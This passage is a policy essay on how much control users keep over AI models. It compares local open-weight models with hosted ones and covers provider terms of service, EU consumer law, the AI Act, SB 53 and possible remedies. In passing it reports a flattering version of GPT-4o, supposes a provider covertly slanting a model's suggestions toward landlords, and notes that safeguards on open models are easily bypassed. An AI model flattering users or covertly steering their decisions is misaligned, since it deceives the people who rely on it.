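If a user runs a model on her own computer, her graphics card may fail, but the developer can't take the model back. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) notes that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. A user who rents a server could still lose the model unless she keeps a copy of the weights somewhere else.

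Running a model locally removes the provider's separate filters but not the refusals trained into its weights, so a downloaded copy of DeepSeek's model would probably still avoid some topics that are sensitive in China. A skilled user can usually get around these refusals. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, the safeguards on open models are easy to bypass because nobody controls access.

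A slant is much harder to remove than a refusal because the user has to discover it first. Nobody can search a model's billions of parameters for the ones that make it suggest a settlement. If the letters in the training data favored settlements over hearings, the copy in the caseworker's office will too, and no provider will correct it. If she suspects the slant, she can write a system prompt telling the model to give hearings equal weight.

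A user's records are safer on her own hardware, but not completely private. If the local model searches the web, its queries go to a search company. A court or the police can also obtain a log stored on her disk. In the *Heppner* case, for example, agents seized the defendant's devices.

### Open weights and fully open models

Publishing a model's data and code lets others investigate any slant in it. *Project Greenhouse* (Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues, October 2026) exactly defines a "fully open and sovereign" model. In this definition, training is a graph of artifacts, such as texts and weights, connected by the computations that turn one into another. A model qualifies only if every artifact and computation that went into its weights is public and depends on nothing proprietary.

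Most open-weight models fail this test because their makers don't publish the training data. Any model built on one of them also fails, even if all the later steps are public. Lin and colleagues accept that tracing has to stop somewhere, so they start from standard public collections of text and don't trace every web page back to its author. The choices of whoever assembled those collections therefore still affect the model.

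With a fully open model, a researcher could remove one source of letters from the training data, retrain the model, and see whether it still favored settlements. That would be very expensive for a large model. Lin and colleagues used only a handful of graphics processors for most of their experiments, but they built a reranker, a small model that sorts documents by how well they answer a query and can't write letters. Some fully open models can write, such as the Olmo series from the Allen Institute for AI, and their users benefit if somebody else does this kind of investigation.

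Lin and colleagues don't expect full independence soon. They think early systems will be hybrids, in which a proprietary model might delegate searches to open ones and then combine the results. If the caseworker used such a system, an open model would choose which documents to read, but a provider's model would still write the conclusion.

Peilivanidis's company paper *Don't Prompt Your Agents. Equip Them* (November 2026) uses "sovereign" more loosely. He complains that people who use hosted models "subscribe to" the cost of automated thinking rather than control it. He also objects to unannounced changes, regional blocks and failures that hit several services together. He proposes running models and tools on local hardware, and accepts open-weight models for this. That addresses all his complaints, but he doesn't mention the trainer's choices, which are why Lin and colleagues want the data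 as well.

### How far open-weight models trail

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into one index of capability. On this index, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January 2026. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Open models lag further behind on some tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of 6 to 7 months in cybersecurity and about 7 months on a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the cybersecurity lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for earlier open models. *How far behind are open models?*, which uses 17 benchmarks, finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers may have tuned open models to the public tests, so the shorter estimates probably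 understate the lag a little.

A lag in months also doesn't measure how much worse an open-weight model is. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released only 3.4 months earlier. But GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the same index, while the best closed model at the time scored 60.

A model that is a few months behind is good enough for most of the caseworker's letters, since she was using nothing better last spring. Open models can also do more demanding work. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judges that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the same coding and agent tasks as closed models. But she couldn't run Kimi K3 at home.

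### What runs at home, and what it costs

The memory a model needs is roughly its number of parameters times the size of each one. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Xinhua (2026). Compressed to 4 bits (half a byte) each, they would take up 1,400 gigabytes, which would require at least 18 data-center GPUs with 80 gigabytes each, before counting working memory. The 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.6 needs about 13.5 gigabytes at the same compression and fits on one gaming card.

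Intelligibberish (2026), a blog, reports that a different version of Qwen 3.6 generates 112 tokens a second on a used graphics card that costs about $800. At that speed, the caseworker would wait about 54 seconds for a letter that takes 6,000 tokens, most of them reasoning she never reads. *The LLM Time Machine* measured 22 tokens a second for the 27-billion-parameter version on a laptop with 128 gigabytes of memory, where the same letter would take about four and a half minutes.

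Models that fit on such machines are further behind the frontier than the largest open models are. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models as capable as the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier, and warned that the lag in real use might be longer. The gap may not widen, because small models are improving quickly. In *The LLM Time Machine*, the best model that could run on the laptop scored 71 on a multiple-choice exam in September 2024 and had 72 billion parameters. By April 2026, the best one scored 86 with 27 billion. In a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman forecast that a model as capable as GLM-5.2 would fit on a single 32-gigabyte card by late 2027.

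An $800 graphics card that lasts three years costs about $22 a month, close to the price of a $20 subscription, if the caseworker already has a computer to put it in. Upkeep costs more. Somebody has to install the software, apply security updates, back up the logs, and test each new model before replacing the old one. If that takes two hours a month at $30 an hour (an invented figure), upkeep costs $60 a month, nearly three times as much as the card.

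Late updates are becoming more dangerous. In an October 2026 report listed by Epoch AI, GLM 5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users into working attacks for about $1,000 each. An attacker could presumably do the same with fixes to the software that runs a local model. The charity may have only one volunteer, who comes in once a week, to install those fixes, whereas a provider has engineers who can repair its servers the same day.

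These costs fall if people share a machine. Twenty caseworkers each writing 15 letters a day would use the $800 card for about four and a half hours a day, and the upkeep would be $3 a month per person. Running a model locally therefore makes more sense for a charity, school or clinic than for an individual. But the staff would depend on whoever administers the machine, who could change the model or read their conversations.

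### The case for hosting

Many people who value control are still better off with a hosted model, partly because of its quality. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Even a small difference in accuracy can outweigh the benefit of running a model locally when an error could lead to a tenant losing her home. If a hosted model made a serious legal error in one letter in 100 and a local model made one in 50 (invented rates), a caseworker writing 300 letters a month would have to catch six errors with the local model instead of three.

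A provider can also repair a hosted model for everyone at once. If OpenAI had published the weights of its flattering version of GPT-4o, it could have released a corrected version, but people who never heard about the problem would have kept using the old one. The same control lets a provider change a hosted model without asking its users, so users who want quick repairs have to accept that power or find some outside check on it.

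Providers can watch for misuse and suspend an attacker's account, which nobody can do with a downloaded copy. Hosted models therefore protect people who never chose to use AI. Supporters of open models reply that these models also help people defend against attacks. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face, a site that distributes models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Its chief, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic named Papadatos calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

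The hospital example is a convincing reason not to publish the most dangerous models, but a much weaker reason for the caseworker to avoid a model that is already public. Attackers can download it whatever she does, and her letters add nothing to the danger. At most, her use slightly encourages companies to publish more models.

Finally, most people can't run a server, including many who ask a model for help because they can't afford a lawyer or a doctor. A provider can also offer crisis support to someone who seems to be in danger, while a model on a laptop will offer only what its training and its owner's settings provide. If everyone followed Stallman's advice, people with money and technical skill would probably lose the least.

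### Who keeps supplying the weights

Someone who runs her own model still relies on others to train the next one. Most of the strongest open-weight models come from a few Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba. These companies don't have to publish the weights of every model they make. Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through an API, although anyone can download smaller models in the same series. Meta published the weights of its Llama models, but its later Muse Spark is also available only through an API.

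States also have a say. On October 16, 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports how the draft would treat different ways of reaching a Chinese model:

- Access from abroad through apps, websites and APIs would stay outside the controls.
- So would technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers.
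- Exports of open-source technology would get simplified licensing.
- The controls would cover deploying a model abroad if it contains restricted technology.

A copy already on the caseworker's computer would therefore be unaffected, but a future release might need a license. That requirement would leave hosted access unrestricted and put conditions on the copies she could keep, which is the reverse of what someone worried about control would want. It makes sense for a government, which can still give orders to a company that runs its models domestically but can't recall a file from a foreign laptop.

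The ministry said that most AI technologies would remain freely exportable. On October 22, an account affiliated with state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). The account said that companies could continue their commercial efforts "as usual" (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). The public comment period ended on November 15.

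So the draft is some way from a ban. Catherine Thorbecke argues in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing isn't stopping the flow of models now but is making clear that it can. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) had argued in August that China's leaders want both openness and control and hadn't settled the balance. In July, Xi Jinping had called for "openness, cooperation and sharing", but also for AI that is secure and controllable. The draft fits Webster's reading well, because it lets releases continue but requires companies to ask first.

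Importing countries' governments can also restrict models. The release of Kimi K3 set off a debate in Silicon Valley over banning Chinese open models (Feng, 2026, *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*). A ban would be hard to enforce against someone running a model on a private laptop, but it could easily stop a charity with auditors and a board from using one.

Still, losing a supply of new weights is much less sudden than losing a hosted model. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable models (RANE describes this as an export control), and anyone abroad who worked with them lost access to them. If all open releases stopped tomorrow, the caseworker's copy would write the same letters next week. But a model that trails closed models by four months today would trail them by sixteen after a year if they kept improving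 at the same pace.

She would also have to give the model the text of any new eviction law. Her letters would be no worse than before, but a landlord's lawyer with a newer model might write better ones. Running a model locally protects her from a provider's sudden decisions, but over time she would still depend on companies and governments for newer models. Fully open models would reduce this dependence if others could pay for the computing power to continue the training.

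### Several providers, a local backup, or a private cloud

Most people can use a second provider rather than rely on only one or run their own server. The second provider serves as a backup and lets the caseworker compare the two providers' answers, which could reveal a slant in one but not a slant that both share.

A local model can serve as a backup for a hosted one. Suppose the caseworker writes 15 letters a day with her usual model, 6 alone, and 11 with a small local model (an invented figure). If the hosted service fails, four tenants go without a letter that day instead of nine. The backup also makes it easier for her to leave a provider that gets worse. She needs to use it now and then to learn which mistakes it makes before she has to rely on it.

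Peilivanidis describes adapters that make such switching easier by letting the same tools work with several hosted models and with local ones. He also reports that small models with ready-made tools beat frontier models without them on complex tasks. Only the small models had tools, so the comparison doesn't show that they are as good as frontier models. But it does suggest that a local backup would do better with tools, such as a program that calculates hearing deadlines, than without them.

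She could also divide the work by sensitivity, using the local model to draft from tenants' stories and the hosted one for general questions about housing law. For a charity with someone to look after the machine, this may be the best arrangement available, because it keeps the most private records in the office and still gives staff a stronger model for hard questions. Staff would have to keep track of which model they were using.

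A third possibility is private computing in the cloud, where a provider runs the model in a sealed part of the processor and uses hardware attestation to prove what is running there. This limits the provider's ability to change the model without users knowing and to keep a record of their conversations. The provider can still withdraw the service, and the trainer's choices remain in the model's weights.

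Some services offer "private" access backed only by a contract. The customer has to trust the company about which model it is running. Asking the model doesn't help, because when Cai and colleagues asked models for technical details such as their size, the answers were correct less than 5% of the time. Stallman writes that a contract is no protection unless the customer "could detect a breach and could really sue". The caseworker's charity has no easy way to detect a breach and little money for a lawsuit.

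## Legal limits on a provider's power

A contract limits a provider only if the provider has promised something in it. Providers promise fairly little in the terms that chat users accept, and how much they promise depends on where the user lives.

### What the contracts promise

In most of the world, OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) let the company update its services "from time to time". OpenAI promises 30 days' notice of changes to the terms that seriously disadvantage a user, but not of changes to the services. It also promises notice and a refund if it discontinues its services, but retiring one model may not count as discontinuing them, since ChatGPT would still be available.

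Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) reserve the right to modify, suspend or discontinue services "at any time without notice to you". Anthropic adds that it will try to give reasonable notice before it stops offering a service.

Users in the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, have more protection. The table compares the terms above with OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, the September 2025 European version of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), and the general terms that Google (2026) uses there.

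| Terms | Notice of a change that makes the service worse | Grounds for suspending a user |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, most countries | No promise | Breach, a legal duty, or risk of harm |
| OpenAI, Europe | 30 days, if the effect on the user is material | The same, judged "reasonably and objectively" |
| Anthropic, most countries | No promise | Suspected breach or a legal duty |
| Anthropic, EEA | 30 days where feasible, if the effect is material | Suspected material breach, a legal duty, or urgent security reasons |
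| Google, EEA | "Reasonable" notice by email, except in urgent cases | Material or repeated breach, a legal duty, or harm to someone |

Anthropic may also end a paid subscription for any other reason if it refunds the unused part, though in the EEA it must give 30 days' notice. Google's promises about quality also vary by country. It promised "reasonable skill and care" in Vietnam but offered its services "as is" in the United States, according to versions of its terms captured in June 2026 by ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks companies' terms.

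Businesses don't necessarily get better terms. Under a 2025 version of its business agreement, OpenAI would email a customer if an update materially reduced what the service could do. The customer then had five business days to decide whether to end the contract. OpenAI didn't promise to send the email before the update.

The contracts also give providers grounds for suspension that few users will have noticed. OpenAI forbids using output about a person for any purpose that could have "a legal or material impact" on them, such as a housing decision. The rule is presumably meant for landlords who screen tenants with ChatGPT. Read literally, though, it would also cover a letter appealing a tenant's eviction, so the caseworker may have been breaking it fifteen times a day.

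If a provider breaks its promises, an American user can recover very little. OpenAI generally limits its liability to $100 or the last twelve months' fees, whichever is more, so someone paying $20 a month could get at most $240. Anthropic's limit is six months' fees, or $120 at the same price. OpenAI also requires most users who haven't opted out to take disputes to private arbitration and doesn't let them join a class action, so a lawyer would have little reason to take such a case.

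### Article 19 and a worse model

The European terms are probably better because the law requires it. Article 19 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019), often called the Digital Content Directive, sets conditions that a company must meet to change a digital service it supplies to consumers on an ongoing basis. A consumer is someone acting outside her trade or profession, so the directive wouldn't cover the charity's account.

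Suppose instead that the caseworker lives in Dublin and pays €240 a year for her own subscription, which she uses in the evenings to write letters for neighbors, unpaid. Her provider switches to a cheaper model that misquotes eviction law more often. Article 19 raises these questions:

1. Did the change go beyond what was necessary to keep the service up to standard? The standard combines what the contract promises with what consumers can reasonably expect. A security fix may well be necessary to meet it, but a switch to a cheaper model isn't.
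2. Does the contract allow the change and give a valid reason for it? The directive's preamble mentions a new technical environment, a growing number of users and other important operational reasons. OpenAI lists changes made "in the usual course of developing our Services", which is so broad that a court might reject it.
3. Did the provider make the change at no extra cost to her, and tell her about it clearly? It has to do both even if the change does her no harm.
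4. Did the change make her access or use worse in more than a minor way? If so, the provider had to tell her reasonably in advance, in a form she could keep, what would change, when, and what she could do about it.
5. Could she keep the old version at no extra cost? If she could, and it still met the standard, she has no right to leave early. Otherwise she can end the contract free of charge within 30 days of the notice or the change, whichever is later.

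If she left after four months, she would get €160 back.

The duty to tell the consumer about even a harmless change appears to rule out most silent changes to consumer services in the EU, if they count as modifications. Whether they do isn't certain. It is hard to say, for example, whether a provider modifies the service when its router starts sending more messages to a smaller model. *Modifications on the digital content or digital service by the trader* (2021), a law-journal article on these rules, discusses what a modification is and when a trader has to make one.

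She may also lose on the question of harm. The preamble calls for an objective test, based on what is normal for services of that type. More misquoted laws would probably count as harm, but losing Rui probably wouldn't, and neither would losing her knowledge of where the old model went wrong, if the new model is as good for everyone else.

A mistake, such as OpenAI's shortening of Extended reasoning in January 2026, may leave the service below standard even though it is hardly a decision to modify the service. Outages also breach the standard if they recur or are more than negligible. The user can then ask the provider to fix the fault and, if that fails, ask for a lower price or end the contract. Once the user has shown evidence of a fault, the provider has to prove that the service met the standard. This helps the user because the provider holds nearly all the technical records.

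But if the provider follows Article 19, she can only leave, not make it bring back the old model. Even if the provider broke the rules, few people would go to court over €160. Lawsuits by consumer groups are a more realistic threat, because EU law allows these groups to sue on behalf of many people at once.

### The AI Act and SB 53

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 regulate models directly, but their duties run mostly to regulators and the public at large.

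Under the AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must keep its technical documentation up to date, show it to regulators on request, and give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and can't do. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. After a major change, the letter-writing app's developer would therefore be entitled to some information, but the caseworker would not be entitled to any.

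The Act gives her more protection against a hidden slant. Article 5 prohibits AI systems that use deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm. A provider that took landlords' money to push settlements might well break this rule. She could complain to an authority, but the Act gives her no right to compensation.

Under SB 53, a developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The largest developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report. They have to justify only material changes to their safety frameworks, which are their published plans for managing such risks. Ristea and Mavroudis describe the law more broadly, as requiring companies to disclose and justify any substantial modification to an AI system. Anyone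 can read the documents the law requires, but only California's attorney general can sue a company for failing to publish them.

SB 53 is a law about catastrophes, so a change of tone or a cut in reasoning time probably would not count as "substantial" under it. The update that made GPT-4o flatter people might not have required a report even if the law had been in force.

### Freedom of thought against a company

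Some scholars start from a person's rights over her own mind rather than from the user's contract. In 2004 Wrye Sententia argued for cognitive liberty as an update of freedom of thought. Cognitive liberty is the claimed right to control one's own mental processes and to be free of interference with them that one hasn't consented to. In 2017 Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno proposed recognizing it as a human right, along with mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity. They were mainly concerned with technologies that read the brain or act on it. In 2021 Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN special rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, wrote a report on freedom of thought that also covered digital technology. He included freedom from impermissible alteration of one's thoughts as part of freedom of thought.

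Reaching a chatbot from there takes four premises:

1. People have a right not to have their thoughts altered by impermissible means.
2. A provider that secretly slants a model's suggestions alters its users' thoughts by such means.
3. The right protects people from companies as well as from states.
4. Users don't give it up by agreeing to use the service.

The autocomplete experiments support half of the second premise, since they did shift opinions. The other half, that the means were impermissible, is a moral question, and Shaheed suggested considering consent, concealment, imbalance of power and harm. A slant that landlords have paid for is hard to defend on all four. But a refusal that the user can see involves no concealment, and retiring a model doesn't obviously alter anyone's thoughts.

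The usual objection to the third premise is that human rights treaties bind states, so the caseworker can't sue OpenAI under one. Defenders reply that states must also protect people from each other, as they do by punishing assault. This is correct, but it only makes the right a reason to pass a law, and the caseworker still can't use it to bring a claim against a provider today. Such a law would also leave a government to decide which influences are improper, and governments are responsible for some of the strictest rules on what models will discuss.

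The objection to the fourth premise is that the user clicked "agree" and can leave. This is a good answer to complaints about influence she knows of, but not to complaints about a hidden slant. She can't consent to something she hasn't heard about, and most people in the autocomplete experiments denied that the assistant had affected them. The objection is also weak if her employer chose the model.

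Freedom of thought is absolute in international law, so a state can't restrict it for public safety the way it can restrict speech. If every model update engaged this right, OpenAI would have needed users' consent to undo the flattering version of GPT-4o. The right is workable only if it covers a narrow class of cases, and covert manipulation seems the best candidate.

Cognitive liberty can also be invoked against measures meant to protect users. Bye and Kuhlmann argue that treating close engagement with a model as a mistake infringes this right. They distinguish limiting what a product does from telling a user that her own experience needs correcting. China's 2026 rules on humanlike AI services forbid engineering emotional dependence, which seems to limit the product. Bye and Kuhlmann report that major platforms responded by removing companion features entirely, so users still lost something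 they valued.

### A duty of loyalty

Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, has proposed a duty that doesn't depend on any theory of the mind. A fiduciary, such as a lawyer or a trustee, must act in someone else's interests. Balkin argues that online companies that collect personal data should be "information fiduciaries", with duties of confidentiality, care and loyalty. Applied to hosted models, the argument goes like this:

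1. The law can impose loyalty on experts whom people have to trust with sensitive information and whose work they can't easily check.
2. Providers invite this kind of trust.
3. So providers should owe their users loyalty.

A provider could dispute the second step by pointing to its terms. OpenAI tells users not to treat answers as a substitute for professional advice, and Anthropic tells them not to rely on any output without confirming it independently. But providers sell their models as tools that save work, and a model whose output had to be checked completely would save little. The disclaimers are better evidence that providers want to avoid liability than that nobody is meant to trust the product.

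Lina Khan and David Pozen made the best-known objection in 2019. Directors of a typical American company owe loyalty to its shareholders, so if the company earns more when people spend longer on its service, its directors can't serve shareholders and users equally well. Balkin replies that companies have to obey the law even when it costs them money, so a legislature can require them to put users first. I think this settles the legal conflict but leaves the commercial one, since staff would still have a strong incentive to test how much disloyalty goes unnoticed.

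Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh other people's interests against profit. Users cannot enforce that balance in court, because only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to do so.

Conflicts of interest between users are a harder problem. The landlord in the caseworker's eviction case may be asking the same model how to win. A law firm would refuse to act for both sides, but a provider with a billion users can't avoid serving both. Its duty would therefore have to be narrower than a lawyer's. The duty might forbid the provider to work against the caseworker for its own profit or for someone who pays it, without requiring the provider to help her win. It would still prohibit selling slanted suggestions or using her tenants' stories against them, but it wouldn't oblige the provider to keep a model running at a loss.

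### What six remedies would cost

More specific rules are easier to enforce than a general right or duty. The table shows which of the provider's five powers each rule would limit.

| Remedy | Change the model | Withdraw it | Restrict topics | Shape suggestions | Keep the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | Partly | Partly | Partly | Only if the provider admits to it | No |
| Guaranteed pinned versions | Yes, for a time | Yes, for a time | Partly | No, any slant stays | No |
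| Public log of changes | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Outside audits | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Independent appeal | No | Yes, for suspensions | No | No | Helps the user retrieve it |
| Release of retired weights | Yes, once retired | Yes | Partly | No | Yes, if she runs the model herself |

The record is the power these remedies limit least, so users depend there mainly on privacy law, including the right to data portability.

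Giving advance notice burdens a provider little beyond the delay. The strongest objection is that the delay leaves people exposed to a dangerous fault and the notice alerts attackers to it. Google and Anthropic already make exceptions for urgent cases in their European terms, but each company decides what is urgent. A law could let providers act first in urgent cases and require them to explain why within, say, a week.

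Guaranteed periods cost more because old versions need servers. If a provider released a version every two months and guaranteed each for a year, it would have six running at once. At the hypothetical minimum of $1 million a month each used earlier, they would cost $6 million a month. For a popular model, this may be a small amount per user. Bye and Kuhlmann cite an estimate that retiring GPT-4o affected 800,000 users, and $1 million divided among them is $1.25 each a month, before the cost of answering their questions. The strongest objection to a guarantee is that it preserves faults, which is a reason to leave filters out of it. The guarantee would also have to cover chat apps, because one limited to pinned versions would not have helped the #keep4o protesters. Wu found that OpenAI never pinned the version they were using.

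A public log is probably the cheapest remedy, but the provider writes it and can leave things out. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a useful example in Git, which programmers use to track versions of their code and which identifies each version by its hash. If a provider logged a hash of its weights and system prompt at every change, an inspector could compare the log with the provider's servers, and competitors could learn almost nothing from the hash of the weights.

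Outside auditors could look for a slant that no user would notice, such as by asking a model for thousands of letters and counting how often it recommends settling. They would need skilled staff and protected access to the provider's systems. The main objection is that they may audit one configuration while users get another. Late in 2025, reports emerged that Grok could generate sexualized images of minors. The European Commission and American state attorneys general acted, but Ristea and Mavroudis write that it remains unclear which version produced the images and which was meant to fix the problem. Audits would therefore work much better with a log of hashes, and better still with hardware attestation.

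In an independent appeal, someone other than the provider would review a suspension, soon enough for the result to help the user. If a provider suspended a million accounts a year, 5% of those users appealed, and each appeal took $20 of a reviewer's time (all invented figures), the appeals would cost $1 million a year. The objection is that many suspended users are fraudsters or attackers, and a detailed explanation teaches them what to avoid next time. But a provider can let suspended users download their files without letting them use the model. For the caseworker, getting her letters back before Thursday's hearing may matter more than winning the appeal. OpenAI already promises European users reasonable efforts to warn them before closing an account so that they can export their data, with exceptions for cases such as likely damage.

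Releasing a retired model's weights would protect users the longest, but the company couldn't recall them or stop anyone from removing the safeguards. GPT-4o can generate speech, for instance, so people might try to make it imitate a real person's voice. Attackers could also study an old model to find tricks that work on its successors. And the company would give away design secrets it may still be using.

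The security risk of releasing a retired model depends on what people can already download. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months, so a general-purpose model that retires after two years is usually weaker than several public ones, and releasing it would add little to an attacker's abilities. A model with unusual skill in biology or hacking could be an exception. A sensible rule might therefore require testing before release and forbid release if the retired model is still more dangerous than what is already public.

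With escrow, a trusted third party would hold the model's weights and release them only under agreed conditions, such as the provider's bankruptcy. Companies sometimes arrange escrow for the source code of important software they buy. Escrow avoids publishing the model, but the holder would have to guard a file that criminals and governments might want to steal. Someone would also have to pay for servers once the weights were released, and whoever ran them would have the same power over returning users that the provider had.
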